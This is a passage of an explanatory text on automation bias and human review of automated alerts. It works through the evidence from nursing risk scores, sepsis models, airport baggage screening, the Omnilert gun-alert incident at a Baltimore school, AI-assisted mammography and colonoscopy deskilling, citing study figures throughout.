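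A less obvious risk is that nurses start to rely on the icon. If a nurse checks a patient less often because the icon is green, the lower count will keep it green. Similarly, extra checks prompted by a yellow icon could move it towards red. The trial's active phases were probably too short to reveal this slow feedback, and the team planned to revise the model between phases. Rossetti and colleagues expect to keep adapting it as record-keeping changes. But retraining creates another problem, because patients whom the system helped to save will appear in the new data as if their nurses had worried needlessly.

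### Testing the signal in other hospitals

Wan and colleagues, including two of CONCERN's developers, tested the idea on records from intensive care units at 208 US hospitals. Of 63,285 patients, 5.4% died or had a cardiac arrest. In the records used for prediction, these patients averaged 37.5 heart-rate entries, compared with 24.7 for the others. The researchers tried to predict the outcome 12 hours ahead from MEWS, from the number of entries, or from both.

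| Data used | Hit rate | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 24% | 12% | 0.67 |
| Number of entries | 23% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.71 |

Counting entries worked about as well as reading them, and combining the two worked better than either alone, which suggests that they provide partly different evidence. Staff would face about seven false alarms for each real one with MEWS alone, and about three with both. Every version missed more than 70% of the patients who later died or had an arrest. The model was simpler than CONCERN because the data had no clock times and could not show which entries were made at odd hours.

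*Documentation-derived nursing process indicators and in-hospital outcomes* found a similar gain in heart-attack patients, which the paper calls clinically modest: adding nursing records to clinical data raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.76. Both studies support the claim that nursing records contain information about risk, but neither showed staff a risk score, so the evidence for the one-third reduction in deaths still comes from a single trial. Withall, in *The CONCERN Implementation Toolkit*, lists three more sites where the team plans to install the system.

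### Epic's sepsis model

A much more widely used alarm performed worse at first. Epic, which sells electronic health records, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that Wong and colleagues independently tested the first version and found an AUC of 0.63, a hit rate of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model raised about seven false alarms for each patient with sepsis it found, and clinicians had to recognise the other two-thirds of cases without it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC in other evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

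Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. This was a clear improvement, but the positive predictive value remained low and staff still got many alerts.

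Even a high AUC doesn't show that an alert gives clinicians new information. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version's inputs include nurses' assessments and the medicines a patient has received. If a doctor suspects sepsis and starts antibiotics, the score may rise because of the antibiotics, and the prediction would count as correct even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. CONCERN also repeats what a clinician already knows, but it passes a nurse's knowledge to doctors who may not have it, while a sepsis alert sent to the doctor who ordered the antibiotics doesn't help. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to count the alerts that came before anyone had begun to treat or test for sepsis.

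Another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, has more encouraging results. It combines vital signs, laboratory results, age and nurses' assessments. At the 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, it alerts the rapid response team directly when a patient reaches the highest risk level. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, while the share of their stays with a team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Unlike in the CONCERN trial, transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the result as an association, so the Becker's headline overstates it. Other improvements at those hospitals over the same period could have contributed to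 the fall in deaths.

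## Security screening: airport X-rays and a school gun camera

An airport screener may work for an entire career without seeing a real bomb, whereas ward nurses see patients deteriorate often enough to learn the signs. The screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag for a few seconds and decides whether the passenger can take it or a colleague should search it. The scanner colours the image by material, typically orange for organic substances and blue for metal, but a knife seen edge-on appears only as a thin line, and a laptop can hide whatever is under it.

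Software can either draw a box around a suspicious area of the X-ray and leave the decision to the screener, or send the bag for a search regardless of what the screener thinks.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find tools among overlapping, see-through objects, a rough imitation of a packed bag. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, even though the tools were no harder to see.

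People have little reason to notice it in themselves. If ten of 1,000 images contain a tool, someone who misses three of them and raises no false alarms is still right 99.7% of the time.

Researchers disagreed about why people miss rare targets. Volunteers answered faster when tools were rare, and Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many misses happened because people were so used to pressing "no" that they pressed it before they could stop themselves. People caught many of these slips when they could take back their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009) that people still often missed some types of rare targets when they could correct themselves. Slips therefore explain some of the effect, probably more of it in easy searches than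 in hard ones.

Wolfe and colleagues found, in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), that when targets are rare, people raise their threshold for reporting one but don't get worse at telling targets from other objects. A higher threshold makes sense for keeping total mistakes low, since nearly every image is harmless, but it is a bad policy at an airport, where a missed bomb does far more harm than a needless search.

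Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe's team found it again in newly trained airport screeners in 2013. People may miss very rare items even more often. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage, and the rarest items had by far the lowest hit rates. The players had nothing at stake, but no laboratory could keep professionals searching bags long enough to test such low base rates.

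### Putting fictional threats in real bags

Airports can raise the base rate artificially. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags or clears the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional and whether the screener caught it. Supervisors get a record of each screener's hits and misses.

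This gives screeners feedback on misses, which inspectors rarely get. It may do less to counter the low-prevalence effect. If the software inserts a threat into one bag in 100, threats are as rare as the tools were when Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of them. In the 2007 experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked better than several other remedies. People kept a good threshold afterwards, even when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

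Measuring one screener also takes time. If someone views 300 bags a shift and sees three fictional threats, it would take 33 shifts to collect about 100 results. Even then, a hit rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A screener who happened to get difficult images would look worse than one who got easy ones. Screeners may also come to recognise the images, in which case their scores would be weak evidence of whether they could spot an unfamiliar bomb.

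The method tests only how well screeners read the image. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of them carried the items on their bodies, where a baggage screener could not have seen them.

### A box on the screen or a diverted bag

A bare block of plastic explosive can look like cheese or chocolate on an X-ray. A bomb that is ready to explode also needs a detonator and usually has wires and a battery, which a trained screener can recognise. An explosives detection system estimates what the objects in a bag are made of and raises an alarm if an object's properties match those of an explosive. It is therefore most useful for finding bare explosives, which are the hardest for a screener to recognise.

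Adrian Schwaninger's research group in Switzerland has tested such systems with working screeners. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018), Hättenschwiler, Sterchi, Mendes and Schwaninger compared three arrangements at two international airports. Screeners worked without the system, saw its alarms and decided for themselves, or had no say over the bags it flagged.

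The system helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives, because they were already good at finding complete bombs. With its help, screeners with less than a year in the job found considerably more of both. Across all screeners, the automatic decision gave the best detection. Its false-alarm rate was slightly higher, but the researchers thought an airport could accept it.

An automatic decision works like the rule on the inspection line described earlier, where a flag from either the person or the machine is enough. When alarms are only shown on the screen, the screener can overrule the machine. Detection was worse in that arrangement than with automatic decisions, so screeners must have dismissed some correct alarms and cleared bags that contained explosives.

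Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger studied the machine's reliability and screeners' willingness to follow it in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020). Explosives are far rarer at an airport than in any such experiment, so the cry-wolf effect is likely to be stronger there. That is another argument for the automatic decision, but it also leads to more searches, which take up staff time and delay passengers.

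### Taking half of the machine's advice

People can also lose accuracy by following an aid too little. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley asked participants to decide whether X-ray images of bags showed a knife, both alone and with an aid that gave a yes-or-no verdict in text and was right 93% of the time. Across three experiments, they varied when the verdict appeared, how certain participants could be about what the knife looked like, and how common knives were.

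The researchers compared the results with several mathematical models of how two judges might combine their opinions. The participants' performance was closest to that of the worst model, in which a person adopts the aid's verdict on a random half of the bags. The result was similar in all three experiments.

A hypothetical example shows how wasteful that is. Suppose half of the bags contain a knife, a participant working alone judges 80% of the bags correctly, and the participant's errors are independent of the aid's.

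| How the participant uses the aid | Bags judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80% |
| Adopts its verdict on a random half of the bags | 86.5% |
| Always adopts its verdict | 93% |
| Overrules it only when the evidence justifies doing so | about 94% |

A participant who behaves like the model does better with the aid than alone, but worse than the aid does by itself. Someone who used the aid as well as possible would overrule it on only about one bag in 40, when the image left almost no doubt, and would do about one percentage point better than the aid. Most people would probably find it hard to defer that often. The person in this example is much less accurate than the aid, and a better screener could add more.

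The aid's own mistakes affect how people search. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 volunteers for *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* The volunteers looked for a target in a noisy image, and some had software that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the other objects. When the marks showed where a target might be, volunteers performed better overall, but they looked at less of the image and missed unmarked targets more often than volunteers without the software. In another experiment, the marks were meant to help identify objects rather than locate them, and they neither clearly improved nor clearly worsened performance.

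An obvious mistake can do lasting damage to people's trust in an automated aid. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006), participants whose aid made errors on easy images disagreed with it more on difficult ones, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. Missed targets and false alarms had similar effects. This distrust is understandable but often poorly reasoned, because software can fail on an image that looks easy to a person and still be right about the hard ones.

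### Software that describes the bag

Automated detection now covers guns, blades and other prohibited items as well as explosives. Most programs can recognise only a fixed list of objects. In *STING-BEE* (2025), Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues tried to reduce that limitation with a model that answers questions about an X-ray in words and marks where a threat is. They trained it on 46,642 scans from an airport-type scanner, covering 21 kinds of threat, each with a written description. They report that it performed better than earlier models on images from other sources, which matters because airports use different machines.

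Their results measure the software, so they don't show whether a screener would find more with its help. A fluent description might persuade a screener more than a plain box does, whether or not it is correct. Test images also need a realistic mixture of bags with and without prohibited items. An older collection, *SIXray* (2019), has more than a million X-ray images, of which 8,929 (about 0.8%) contain a prohibited item. Even that rate is much higher than any airport would see for bombs.

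### A cancelled alarm at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating Doritos after football practice, and gun-detection software had flagged him as possibly armed. The software, from the Virginia company Omnilert, searches images from the school district's existing cameras. The Banner reports that the district has about 9,500 cameras and a three-year, $2.6 million contract for the software.

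People were supposed to check every alert before police got involved. Omnilert's spokesperson told The Banner that the company's monitoring team looked at the image, thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the district within seconds. The district's safety staff then had to confirm or cancel the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman, gives most of the timeline below. The dispatch time comes from the students' later legal complaint, as described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four*.

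| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, its safety manager and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 p.m. | The precinct dispatches officers |
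| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers therefore reached the right answer within two minutes, and police arrived 17 minutes later. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for* places the cancellation after the search, but the joint statement places it before, as do Omnilert and the students suing it.

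### How the cancellation got lost

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025. According to The Banner's account of the findings, 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Most received it only for information, and the principal was not among those responsible for confirming or cancelling it.

She got the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the student's hand. She also tried to reach the safety staff. She noticed the text cancelling the alert only after police had told her that the school grounds were clear. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook that text.

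The complaint alleges that she took a screenshot and sent it to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the precinct. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, adds that she acknowledged in her message that the object might not be a weapon. If so, her doubt was not passed on to the officers, since they were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". Uncertainty was lost in a similar way at Marshall, where the analyst's "unreliable" had become "false" by the time it reached the operators.

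It is unclear why none of the ten police recipients stopped the response. According to the complaint, everyone who had received the alert also got the cancellation notice, and a police sergeant was among those who cancelled the alert. But the precinct heard about the supposed gun from the school's officer, outside the alert system, so cancelling the alert did not stop the call.

The officers could have caught the mistake too. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert that falsely identified* describes them gathering around the picture after the search, and several concluding that it looked more like a bag than a weapon. The students' lawyer told Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun, US teenagers' lawsuit*, that all the officers had photos of the boy holding the crisps. If they had looked closely before they arrived, they might have approached differently.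 But officers told that someone is armed can't safely assume otherwise from one blurry image, and these officers may have had only a minute or two to study it.

### "The program did what it was supposed to do"

The district's superintendent said this at the time, and Omnilert likewise maintained that its system had operated as designed. They were right in a narrow sense, since the software flagged something gun-like and district staff rejected the alert. But the review was meant to prevent a needless police response, and it did not. The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. A district spokesperson initially said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should work directly with the central security office.

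Omnilert changed its tone in November 2026, after Allen and three friends sued. It told TMZ that the incident should not have happened and that it was truly sorry (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). It also stressed that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled. The students allege unreasonable search and false imprisonment, among other things, and want the court to stop the district from using the system until it improves its training and protocols. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the district still uses Omnilert.

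Accounts of what triggered the alert differ. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of his hand, near his hip or pocket, with an object extending slightly beyond his fingers. Allen remembered holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out", according to Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student holding*. According to the complaint, the software's confidence score was 90%. The software had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and fewer than 1% had required police, so a score like that can't be read as the chance that the student had a gun.

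The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents that last figure as 99% false positives, which may overstate the error. If the software flags a realistic toy gun or an officer's holstered pistol, it has arguably worked as intended, although nobody needs to call the police. Even so, reviewers cancelled or resolved at least 99 alerts for every one that needed a police response, so the alerts in such a system are usable only because people check them.

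The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects only objects and does not use race or gender. The grandfather of Allen, who is Black, remains unconvinced. The inspector general's reasoning does not rule out bias, because software can make more mistakes about some people without using race as an input, for instance if dark objects are harder to distinguish against dark skin. Comparing false-alert rates between groups of students would be a better test. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

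### Where the human check failed

A baggage screener who clears a bomb has made a wrong judgement that better images, more practice or a better aid might have prevented. The three reviewers at Kenwood could hardly have judged faster or better, so better eyesight or better explanations from the software would not have changed what happened after 7:06.

The district intended police to come only if the software flagged a gun and the safety staff agreed. In practice, anyone who had received the alert could start a police response alone. If the system had sent 3,000 alerts that staff later cancelled, each to 15 people, there would have been 45,000 chances for someone to miss a cancellation and call the police. Even if recipients did so only once in 45,000 times, the district should have expected about one needless police response.

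The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color when mistaking* reports a further warning that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators. Training may make a repeat less likely, but it relies on every recipient remembering the procedure while they think a student has a gun.

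Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team. Its head of school safety told The Banner that there had been no false positives. He presumably meant no needless police responses, since he also described asking principals to identify students in flagged pictures, some of whom had been playing with toy weapons. His district is smaller than Baltimore County's, so it has also had fewer chances for an error.

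None of these changes would help with a gun that never appears on camera. Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a student shot two others, killing one, and then killed himself. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that, according to the company, he had not shown the weapon in view of a camera running the software. The reviewers had no alert to judge, and as with the firefighters' gas meter at Marshall, the absence of an alarm was weak evidence of safety.

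## Breast screening and colonoscopy: expert readers with AI

In breast screening, as in baggage screening, almost every image shows nothing dangerous. Swedish radiologists find about five cancers for every 1,000 women they screen, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram to reduce misses. AI software could take over some of this reading and point out cancers that a radiologist might overlook. But experiments show that wrong advice from software can mislead even very experienced radiologists. In MASAI, a randomised trial with almost 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support nevertheless found more cancers than radiologists without it, and needed 44% fewer readings.

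### Deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system whose suggestions the researchers had chosen themselves. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study, gives the size of each group of radiologists.

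| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job and still got over half of the cases wrong when the system's advice was wrong. Experience helped most when the system's suggested category was too high, the kind of error that leads to needless tests.

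The radiologists also departed from the advice about a fifth of the time when it was right, so they were not simply copying it. If the rates in the table hold for the 40 test cases, the inexperienced group rated about 62% of them correctly, while someone who always followed the advice would have scored 70%.

The experiment can't show how much of the drop the advice caused, because nobody rated the same mammograms without it. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged this. Skitka's flight experiment did have an unaided group. If inexperienced radiologists would have got half of the 12 cases right on their own, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points, half the drop shown in the table.

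The figures are also a poor guide to what happens in a clinic. The advice was wrong on 30% of the test cases, and radiologists would presumably soon stop trusting a real product that failed so often. The researchers chose which cases got wrong advice, while a real program's mistakes probably cluster on images that are unusual or hard to read. A wrong BI-RADS category does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, because two neighbouring categories can lead to the same treatment.

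Another experiment tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their median hit rate fell from 71% to 39% when the software missed the cancer. In those cases, they also fixed their gaze on the images less often and for less time. This looks like the weak form of automation bias, because they seem not to have looked for contrary evidence.

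### Real false alarms in brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested radiologists using real mistakes made by a commercial program. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, in scans of 20 patients. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once without the program and once after seeing its findings. In ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

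Each group had three radiologists, so it made 30 judgements about these ten scans. The reading times are averages for all 20.

| Experience | Rated "certainly no aneurysm", alone → with AI | Recommended a follow-up MRI, alone → with AI | Seconds per scan, alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 | 228 → 164 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 | 157 → 126 |
| Very experienced | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 | 154 → 118 |

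The false alarms clearly influenced the inexperienced radiologists, who were trainees with a year or less in brain imaging. The changes in the other two groups' ratings and recommendations were small enough to be due to chance. All three groups read about 20% to 30% faster with the program.

The trainees, who also had the most to gain, found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the program. With the program, they reported aneurysms that weren't there in 34% of patients, up from 19%, though the increase was not statistically significant. They seem to have lowered their threshold for reporting one, which would explain both changes, but the program probably also drew their attention to aneurysms they had not seen at all.

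AI can mislead experts too, as it did Dratsch's five most experienced radiologists. The very experienced group in Kim and colleagues' study consisted of only three specialists, and a specialist in brain arteries has learned to recognise harmless vessel loops. The study also provides little evidence about omission errors, because Kim and colleagues picked scans in which the program had found something. Many of the radiologists said they were not worried about the program missing an aneurysm.

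Two of the nine said that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up a finding from the program even if they doubted it. Radiologists may therefore order a needless MRI to protect themselves rather than because of automation bias, and training them to be more sceptical would not prevent this.

### Pathologists who overruled the program

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, found more resistance to wrong advice, but only when the advice overstated the disease. Eight pathologists examined 115 slides of tissue from the larynx, with and without a program that graded each slide from normal to invasive cancer. The program graded three precancerous slides as cancer, and the pathologists corrected all three, even though it had displayed high confidence in two of them.

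The eight pathologists did worse when the program missed a cancer. They made 312 judgements of cancer slides with the program's help and missed the cancer 35 times. In 19 of these cases, the program had missed it too. Five times, a pathologist was wrong along with the program about a slide they had read correctly without it. The program had displayed low confidence on all the cancers it missed, but less experienced pathologists followed it anyway.

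Even so, the pathologists detected 88.8% of cancers with the program, up from 82.7% without it, so their misses fell from about 54 to 35. If at least five of those 35 were new, the program must have helped them avoid at least 24 of the original 54.

### How the Swedish trial used AI

The MASAI trial compared two ways of running a breast screening programme. It was not designed to detect radiologists following bad advice. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to the usual two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists would read it.

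| Risk score | Radiologists | Suspicious areas marked? | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | Read as usual |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | Read first, then switch on the marks |
| 10 | Two | Yes | Read first, then switch on the marks |
| 9.8 or more, within the group scoring 10 | Two | Yes | Also recall the woman for further tests unless the finding is obviously false |

This is triage, but a person judges every case, unlike in the olive oil scheme. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations. In the trial it gave that score to 7.2%, so one radiologist, instead of two, read the great majority of examinations in the AI group. Radiologists in both groups could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together.

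Radiologists could see the risk score before they began, and the researchers wanted it to influence them, which they called a "beneficial bias". Wolfe's experiments showed that people tend to raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. A radiologist who sees a score of 10 has reason to lower that threshold, and one who sees a score of 2 can be stricter, which should prevent some false alarms. However, examinations with low scores get only one reader, who may miss a cancer because they expect to find nothing.

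The marks stayed hidden until the end of the reading, so radiologists had formed an opinion before they saw them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) used a similar order with ten trainees, who rated 223 breasts and reconsidered their ratings with AI four weeks later. The trainees changed only 9.7% of their ratings. They identified 82.3% of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0%, but some of that gain may have come from looking twice.

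### More cancers, fewer readings

Hernström and colleagues reported the detection results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear mammogram, before the next screening or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of these cancers in each group.

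| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and recalled only seven more healthy women. They did 44% fewer readings, but the time saved could be smaller if checking the AI's marks makes each reading longer.

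The readers also often overruled the program. They were instructed to recall women in the highest-risk group, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in it and judged the other 400 or so to be fine. Some of the flags they dismissed may have been correct.

Interval cancers are the main safety check, because they include cancers that a single radiologist missed and a second might have caught. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. It passed, because the rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The 12% difference could easily be due to chance, though Lund University presents it as a benefit. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that supports AI in screening, calls the difference nonsignificant.

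The higher hit rate also needs careful interpretation. In this trial, it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, or 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have come to light within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but even the most favourable end of the confidence interval implies only about 33 fewer.

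Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have gone unnoticed until at least the next screening. Finding them earlier could make treatment easier and save lives, though some may have been cases of *overdiagnosis*, cancers that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues point out that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the number of low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not rise. But 33 of the additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening would suggest that radiologists had mainly found the additional ones earlier. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

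The benefit seems to have grown during the trial. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the interim result for the first 80,000 women as 244 cancers with AI and 203 without. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 94 and 59 among the last 26,000 or so, a proportionally much larger gap, though some of the increase may be luck. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the program and trusted it more after seeing that women they had recalled did have cancer. But radiologists can come to trust the program more than the evidence justifies, because a cancer that both they and the program missed may not come to light for a year or more.

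### How an aid can cause errors and still help

Dratsch and colleagues measured how well radiologists perform when the AI's advice is wrong. MASAI measured how well a screening programme performs across all its patients, and the AI was presumably right for most of them. A programme using AI can therefore do well overall even if its radiologists do badly when the AI is wrong.

Suppose 100 women have breast cancer and a radiologist working alone would find 71 of the cancers. The software marks 90 of the 100. For the 10 it misses, the radiologist's hit rate falls to about 39%, as in the eye-tracking experiment. For the 90 it marks, we assume the hit rate rises to 87%.

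| | Cancers the software marks | Cancers the software misses | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Found by the radiologist alone | 64 | 7 | 71 |
| Found by the radiologist with the software | 78 | 4 | 82 |

With the software, the radiologist finds 14 cancers they would have missed alone and misses three they would have found. The programme finds 11 more cancers overall, but three women are worse off because their radiologist used the software. The pathologists' results had the same pattern.

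How often the software fails decides whether the trade is worthwhile. If it misses a share $m$ of the cancers, the radiologist's hit rate with its help is

$$0.87(1-m) + 0.39m$$

This falls to the unaided 71% when $m$ is one third. So in an experiment where the advice is wrong on 30% of test cases, even a useful design might barely help people.

A program may fail more often in practice than in testing. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, used software that had done well on its laboratory test set of bone X-rays but was right on 12 of 21 clinical examinations. Calling every examination normal would also have been right 12 times. The software's feedback improved the accuracy of radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, except when it was wrong. The feedback did not help students with the images that showed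 an injury or disease.

MASAI's results also depend on who read the mammograms. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening, and most read over 5,000 examinations a year. They were more like the specialists in Kim's study, who weren't swayed by false alarms, than the trainees. The trial used one AI program and one make of mammography machine, in a region that recalls few women. According to the European position paper, other programmes have reported increases in detection of 17% and 18%, but without random assignment. MASAI also had no group in which one radiologist read alone without AI, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the marks, the scores or the choice of cases for a second reader.

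### Polyp detection and unaided skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for polyps in the large bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into cancer. AI software can highlight possible polyps on the live video. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed.

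Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which the software raised the adenoma detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial with 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in one with 1,058. The additional adenomas in the first trial were mostly small, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients got cancer. More recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the size of the benefit.

Doctors who get used to the software may also become worse at finding polyps without it. This loss of unaided skill is called *deskilling*. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. According to Sánchez, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. A drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size, although the true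 drop could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 points.

Deskilling is only one possible cause. The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time, such as a heavier workload, could have contributed. The patients may also have differed, because once a clinic has the software, its doctors may use it for the patients most likely to have adenomas and examine the others without it. The published odds ratio of 0.69 is slightly further from 1 than the 0.73 from the raw numbers, presumably because the researchers adjusted for differences they knew about. Differences they did not record could still have affected the result.

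The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less attentively. A doctor used to prompts may wait for them out of habit even when the software is off. If so, the effect might wear off within days of working without the software, whereas a doctor who had lost the ability to recognise a flat polyp would need retraining. A before-and-after comparison of detection rates cannot distinguish lost skill from reduced attention.

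### Switching the software off again

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
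|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

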